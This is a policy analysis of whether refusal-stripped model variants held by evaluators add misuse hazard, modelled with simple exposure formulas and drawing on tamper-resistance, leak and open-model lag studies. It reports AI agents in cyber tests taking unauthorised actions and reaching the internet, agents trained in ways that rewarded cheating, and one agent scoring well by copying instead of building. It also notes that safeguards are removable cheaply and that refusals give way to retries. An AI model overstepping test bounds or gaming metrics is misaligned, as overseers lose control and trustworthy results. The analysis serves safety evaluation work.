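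Even for accidents, reduced safeguards were one cause among several. OpenAI also blames training that had rewarded cheating, agents that picked up goals from one another, and tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. The large improvement in OpenAI's follow-up experiments came from better instructions and software around the model. The experiments did not show what restoring the model's refusals would have done. An evaluator who strips the refusals from an open-weight model can still give it clear instructions and watch what it does.

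The value of t is also hard to estimate. About one in twelve of AISI's runs included an unauthorised action. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. These figures are not comparable, because AISI had allowed internet access in every run, while Anthropic was searching a broad set of tests for any in which a model might have got online. The rate also varied greatly between models in the same test.

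Still, the lesson about accidents probably applies to stripped open-weight models. One working as an agent could go after the wrong target in the same way, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. If that model went after the wrong target, no developer could shut it down from outside, so the evaluator's own controls would be the only ones.

### Ways to lower exposure, and what they cost

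Remote access is the surest way to stop an outside evaluator from losing the weights, but an evaluator who can only send requests cannot fine-tune the model or examine its activations, and so could miss knowledge that unlearning had hidden but not removed.

Charnock and colleagues favour a compromise in which the evaluator uses some of the deeper tools through an API while the developer keeps the weights. Setting this up takes staff time and experience that a company may lack. Nobody can repeat the test later unless the developer keeps the same version available. Organisations that strip refusals from open-weight models can do the same internally by keeping one guarded copy and letting their researchers send requests to it.

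Deleting a variant after the test ends its exposure, provided that the evaluator finds every copy. A variant that differs from a public model only in its refusals is easy to replace, but one that needed special training or a separate pretraining run is much harder to replace. Deletion can also destroy evidence. Anthropic investigated its incidents by restarting the models at chosen points and changing the information they were given. It could not have done this for the incident involving a research model if it had deleted that model.

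Encryption suits a variant that an evaluator needs to keep but is not using. The stored weights are only as safe as the keys, and a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Secure enclaves, which shield data while a computer is working on it, could reduce the risk of exposing the decrypted weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

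Keeping tests offline makes both leaks and accidents less likely. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to work offline by default. Testers may connect only to the model's own API and must check the setup before each evaluation. Offline results may understate what an attacker with internet access could achieve. AISI allowed internet access for that reason, but now requires a specific justification for it.

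OpenAI's models reached the internet although the company had not given them direct access, so offline tests need further protection. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic asks its testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Testers must also tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it live, so they can stop a run that goes out of bounds. These measures take time and computing power, but they hide much less of a model's ability than refusals do, because a model that stays within the test can still show how well it attacks its assigned targets.

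Tightening security can also interrupt testing. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on October 1 that the institute could resume most of its work. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Such pauses reduce the chance of another accident, but in the meantime developers and governments lack the evidence from those tests.

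An evaluator can also publish test results without releasing the variant's weights or the method for making it, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models. Other researchers then cannot check the work as closely as Rosati and colleagues checked Deep Ignorance.

Anthropic took a middle course with the Mythos 5 incident at its partner by publishing the transcript and agreeing to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff. Arrangements like this matter most for unfiltered twins, because other researchers cannot easily recreate them and evaluators have the most reason to keep them private.

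## Does a working defence raise the hazard of a stripped variant?

By the earlier formula, a stripped variant adds q(1 − p)H of hazard, so a defence that lowers p raises that added hazard. Real defences, evaluators and attackers may not fit the formula. Researchers have published parts of this argument. Bowen and colleagues noted that a helpful-only model is one more model to steal, and Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, warned that safeguards which only seem to work lead people to underestimate danger. The full argument below is a reconstruction that none of them has put forward, and the calculations that test it are illustrations, not estimates.

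### The argument

1. A defence makes an open-weight model harder to convert for people who would misuse it.
2. The evaluator's variant lacks the defence.
3. The variant might reach some of those people.
4. They have no equally good alternative.

Therefore the variant adds more hazard than it would if the model had no defence.

In the earlier calculation, the variant cancels only 1% of a defence's benefit when q is 0.01. Someone who accepts all four premises therefore has a reason to guard the variant more carefully, but no reason to leave the defence out.

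### Whom the defence stops

By the earlier estimates, undoing current defences costs from a few dollars for TAR to under $100 for the Deep Ignorance filter, so they may not stop any attacker who matters. But an attacker working on a filtered model also needs the missing data and some skill. Those requirements might stop a novice while barely slowing a skilled group, so the hazard has to be estimated separately for each.

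Suppose the defence cuts a novice's chance of getting a harmful model from 0.9 to 0.1, and a skilled group's chance only from 0.95 to 0.90. Without the defence, the novice would get the model mostly by downloading one that someone else has stripped. Exposure is 0.01 for both, and H is the harm each would do with the model.

| | Novice | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard without the variant, before → after the defence | 0.9H → 0.1H | 0.95H → 0.90H |
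| Variant adds, before → after | 0.001H → 0.009H | 0.0005H → 0.001H |
| Total with the variant, before → after | 0.901H → 0.109H | 0.951H → 0.901H |

The premise is true of the novice, for whom the defence prevents a great deal of harm and multiplies the variant's contribution by nine. It is nearly false of the skilled group, for whom the defence does little of either. If the skilled group could do ten times as much harm as the novice, their combined harm would fall by only 12%, because the defence would leave most of the skilled group's harm in place.

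The novice's figure also holds only if no skilled person converts the model and posts the result. One upload could put the novice's chance back near 0.9, and someone would probably make one, since conversion costs under $100. The difference between novices and skilled people may also be shrinking. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, could help people get round safeguards by modifying biological AI models or building new ones.

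### Whether an evaluator can make the variant

The argument that a working defence makes a stripped variant more hazardous seems to fail, because a defence strong enough to stop attackers may also stop evaluators. If evaluators cannot break the defence, they have no stripped variant that could leak. If they can break it with little effort, attackers could do the same, so the defence was not making it much harder to strip the model's refusals.

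It survives where evaluators have more resources than the people they worry about. Let C be the conversion cost, a the most that an attacker can spend and e the most that the evaluator can spend. A variant that the evaluator makes adds much hazard only if:

a < C ≤ e

This range accounts for the data and expertise an attacker needs, as well as the money. TAR and RMU fall below it for almost any attacker. A well-filtered model might fall inside it, since O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a suitable training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. An institute with biologists on its staff could manage that more easily than a lone novice.

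The objection does not hold when the developer supplies the variant. A developer who has unlearned, filtered or otherwise defended a model may still have an unprotected version, and can hand it over without having to break the defence, however strong it is. The argument therefore applies best to earlier checkpoints, unfiltered versions and models with removable modules still attached, and less well to copies that evaluators strip for themselves.

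One might reply that the developer's copy was already there to steal, so the evaluator's adds nothing new. It does add something, because a thief now has two places to try. If the developer's copy gets out with probability q_d and the evaluator's with probability q_e, independently, the evaluator's copy adds:

q_e(1 − q_d)(1 − p)H

With q_d at 0.01, that is only 1% less than if the evaluator's copy were the only one.

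If nobody could break the defence and nobody kept an unprotected copy, q would be zero and the variant would add nothing. But evaluators would know less about what the model can do, because they couldn't remove its refusals either. Murphy and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that refusals will fail and that the model will help with any request as fully as it can. Evaluators cannot learn from harmless questions what abilities an attacker with more time might restore to the model.

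### Who could get hold of it

The published incidents at evaluators were accidents during tests, not thefts, and a developer can offer remote access without handing over the weights. These are good reasons to think q is small, but a small q only scales down the variant's contribution. A bigger problem for the argument is that the people most able to steal a variant need one least.

The example above unrealistically gives the novice and the skilled group the same exposure. A novice cannot break into a guarded laboratory and would get the variant only if a thief published it. Suppose the skilled group steals it with probability 0.01 and then publishes it one time in ten. The novice's exposure is then 0.001, and with the defence in place the variant adds 0.0009H for the novice, rather than the 0.009H in the earlier example. The defence still multiplies the variant's contribution by nine.

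The number of novices could reverse that. A published copy is available to all of them at once, so with a thousand novices the expected addition is 0.9H, while the one skilled group still accounts for 0.001H. Nearly all of the extra hazard would come from possible publication. The argument also applies to some people who are neither novices nor experts, such as an employee who has access to the weights but cannot train a model, or someone who has bought a stolen login.

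### Whether an unprotected model is just as good

For most open-weight models today, people do have an equally good alternative. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index of general ability. Amazon's Ergo, which became available for download on December 1, scored 323, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, available since November 4, scored 337. If Amazon had given Ergo an unbreakable defence, anyone who wanted a stripped model of that general ability could have turned to Kimi instead, so an evaluator's stripped Ergo would have added very little to the hazard.

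However, the alternative has to match the stripped model in the skill the person wants. Ergo beat every other open model on Amazon's test of very long software tasks, so a stripped Ergo might still have been worth stealing for that kind of work.

Some alternative open models refuse so little that they hardly need stripping. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was set. Safeguards also did little to impede the tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

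A helpful-only version of a leading closed model is different, because no open model matches it yet. Several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up, by finding when a closed model first reached the score of the best open one. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate for cybersecurity.

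| Source and subject | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

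The cybersecurity figures are rougher. AISI found a lag of four months on tests of particular skills and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, but considered the network result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, just below the 162 scored by GPT-5.5, a closed model from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

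The variant adds less harm once a comparable open model arrives, so a lag of only a few months limits its total effect. Let H now be the harm a person would do in one month with the model, and keep q at 0.01. Until the comparable model arrives, p is 0.01 and the variant adds 0.0099H a month. Afterwards, p is 0.9 and the variant adds 0.001H a month. The table gives the total over a year.

| When a comparable unprotected model appears | Variant adds over the year |
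|---|---|
| It is already available | 0.012H |
| After 3 months | 0.039H |
| After 6 months | 0.065H |
| Not within the year | 0.119H |

If an alternative becomes available after three months, the stripped variant adds about a third of the hazard it would add if none ever did. An evaluator with limited security resources should therefore concentrate them on the newest models and on the subjects where open models are furthest behind.

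These lags probably understate a thief's head start because they are measured from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders will have to wait longer to match an unreleased model, such as one an evaluator is testing before release or one a developer is guarding for research.

The attacker's alternative model may also be good enough without matching the stripped one. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. A stronger stripped model might build such attacks more cheaply or reliably, but it would not give the attacker a new ability.

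### Rebuilding a protected tool

Someone without an unprotected model might build a substitute. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio tested how well AI agents can do this for specialised biological software. They asked four coding agents to recreate three published tools. One was a molecular design tool whose developer had kept its code and weights private. The others were the public tools ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures.

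The agents had no internet access. They received the training data, 12 hours on a single processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. A separate program scored each rebuilt tool on one function and expressed the result as a percentage of the original's score. The table shows the average of three attempts with the full paper. The costs are averages over all agents.

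| Agent | Private molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (by copying) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost of an attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate new ones. Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but almost none of its structures contained the flat sheets found in most natural proteins. The time limit may explain part of the failure, because RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero under the same conditions.

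An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents focused on one metric that the original developers had less reason to maximise. For the private tool, that metric was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may be useless.

Memory could account for some of the agents' success. In 24 of the 72 attempts, an automated judge found clear or suggestive signs that agents were recalling details they had not been given. Of these 24, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied tool, and only 3 involved the private one. The results with the private tool are therefore better evidence that agents can work from a description, although that tool was also the simplest of the three.

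Withholding the full paper made little difference. The average score on ProteinMPNN was 84.5% with only the abstract, compared with 92.2% with the paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping code private does not by itself give a developer control over what a tool can do. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) argues that managed access, in which a developer lets only approved people use a tool, may not prevent misuse if outsiders can reconstruct the tool from limited public information.

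For a small tool that an agent can rebuild for less than $20, p is already high and a stolen variant adds little, however good the defence on the public version. This assumes the attacker has the data, which the experiment supplied. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more work on controlling access to data, and studies of pretraining filters also support that approach. Their result does not apply to general language models, which nobody can rebuild overnight on a single processor. For those models, the alternative has to be one that someone else has released.

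### When thieves turn to the variant

Defences could increase the total hazard only if they also increased exposure, because with exposure fixed, the total falls whenever p does. Exposure may increase, since people who can no longer convert the public model have a new reason to steal the variant. Anthropic strengthened its security partly because it expected Mythos to attract well-resourced attackers.

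Let the defence cut p to p′ while exposure rises from q to q′. The chance that a person ends up with no harmful model is (1 − p)(1 − q) before and (1 − p′)(1 − q′) after. The total stays the same when the two are equal, which gives:

break-even exposure: q′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − p′)

| Cut in the chance of another route | Exposure before | Exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
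| 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.019 |

Going from almost no protection to good protection is worthwhile under almost any assumption about thieves, since the variant would have to reach nearly nine people in ten to cancel the benefit. The benefit of improving a defence that already works well is less certain. A cut from 0.10 to 0.05 does no good if exposure rises about sixfold, and neither does a cut from 0.01 to 0.001 if exposure doubles.

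The middle row is easier to judge as a count of people. Of 1,000 people who want a harmful model, 100 could get one by other routes before the defence improved and 50 can afterwards, so the improvement blocked 50 people. At the old exposure of 0.01, the variant would reach 9.5 of the 950 who now have no other route. It would have to reach 59 of them to cancel the gain. The difference of 49.5 is the 50 people who were blocked, minus the 0.5 of them whom the variant would have reached anyway.

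So even if every blocked person turned to theft and succeeded, the total would only return to its earlier level. It can rise higher only if the variant also reaches people who could not have converted the model themselves, most likely because a thief publishes it, and one successful thief might be enough. The claim that defences backfire therefore depends on whether a better defence makes a public leak much more likely, and nobody has measured that.

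The threshold is lower if the variant is more useful to an attacker than any public model they could convert. If it does twice the harm, exposure of about 0.035 cancels a cut in p from 0.10 to 0.05. A model with its removable modules attached could be such a variant, since it may be better at the dangerous subject than a converted public version.

The evaluator also influences q′. A developer who announces a stronger defence but leaves the unprotected copy under the old security makes the copy more attractive without making it harder to take. Improving both together avoids this problem, and a developer who already has a strong defence may do more good by spending the next dollar on securing the copy.

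### When developers trust the defence

A defence may change the behaviour of developers as well as thieves. A developer who believes that a model resists tampering may release a more capable one, or publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. Murphy and colleagues call this risk compensation. They recommend that anyone deciding whether to release a fine-tunable model treat it as the most dangerous version of itself.

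If the defence works, the developer can release a more harmful model without raising the total. With q at 0.01, cutting p from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the total from 0.901H to 0.109H, so the new model could be about eight times as harmful before the total exceeded its earlier value. Cutting p from 0.10 to 0.05 allows for a model only 1.8 times as harmful. These comparisons assume that the developer would have released the weaker model anyway. If the developer would otherwise have kept the weights private, the defended release has to be compared with a much lower baseline.

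If the defence doesn't work, any increase in the model's harmfulness raises the total hazard. The chance of another route is still 0.9, so a model three times as harmful makes the total three times as large. A developer who had chosen a model based on TAR's original test results would have made this mistake in good faith.

None of this is an argument against building defences. Murphy and colleagues want more research on models that stop working when someone tries to retrain them, but they object to relying on a protection before anyone has shown that it works.

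### When someone breaks the defence later

A defence may also work on the day of release and fail months later. Suppose p is 0.01 while the defence holds and 0.9 once somebody has published a way round it. When the defence fails, the variant becomes about a tenth as hazardous, but the total hazard rises from 0.0199H to 0.901H. An evaluator looking only at the variant would conclude that things had improved. The evaluator could relax some of the security around that copy, but only because anyone can now make one.

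Release is irreversible, as Casper and colleagues stress, so the developer cannot undo the damage. A new version with a repaired defence does not protect anyone from the old one.

Releasing a stronger model because it has a defence is riskier if the defence might later be broken. An undefended model has a total of 0.901H. A stronger, defended model that is three times as harmful has a total of 0.06H if the defence holds and 2.70H if it fails. Assuming any failure comes soon after release, the stronger model is worse on average when the chance of failure is above about 32%. Given how TAR, RepNoise and RMU fared with outside testers, a developer would need unusually good evidence to justify a lower estimate.

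A temporary defence can still be worth having. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people who protect computer networks can use the best closed systems before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. A defence on an open-weight model could extend that time. Once an equally capable unprotected model is available, breaking the defence gives an attacker little that is new, so a defence that holds for six months may have done most of the good it could do. The evaluator's variant stops being a special hazard at about the same time, because it also offers an attacker little that is new.

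### Closed models as the limiting case

As defences on open-weight models improve, those models become more like closed models, which outsiders cannot retrain because they don't have the weights. The developer of a closed model can make a helpful-only version at any time, and for some months no open model is as capable. The premises about conversion, the missing defence and the lack of alternatives therefore all hold without any tamper-resistant training, leaving only exposure to control. Outsiders have a low but not zero chance of finding another route, because they can still try to get past the refusals with prompts, or steal the ordinary version and retrain it.

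Developers have treated this as a security problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published commitments, lists information security alongside the safeguards on deployed models. It would make no sense for a company to weaken the refusals on its public service just to reduce its helpful-only copy's share of the hazard. Weakening the defence on an open-weight model to reduce the share that comes from the evaluator's variant would be the same mistake.

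The comparison is less exact for closed models that customers can fine-tune, because they can alter the model's behaviour without holding its weights. The company can still filter what the altered model writes. Murphy and colleagues apply their advice to these models as well as to open ones.

AISI notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor, repair or withdraw it. A well-defended open-weight model could therefore be more dangerous than a closed one even if both had the same p on the day of release.
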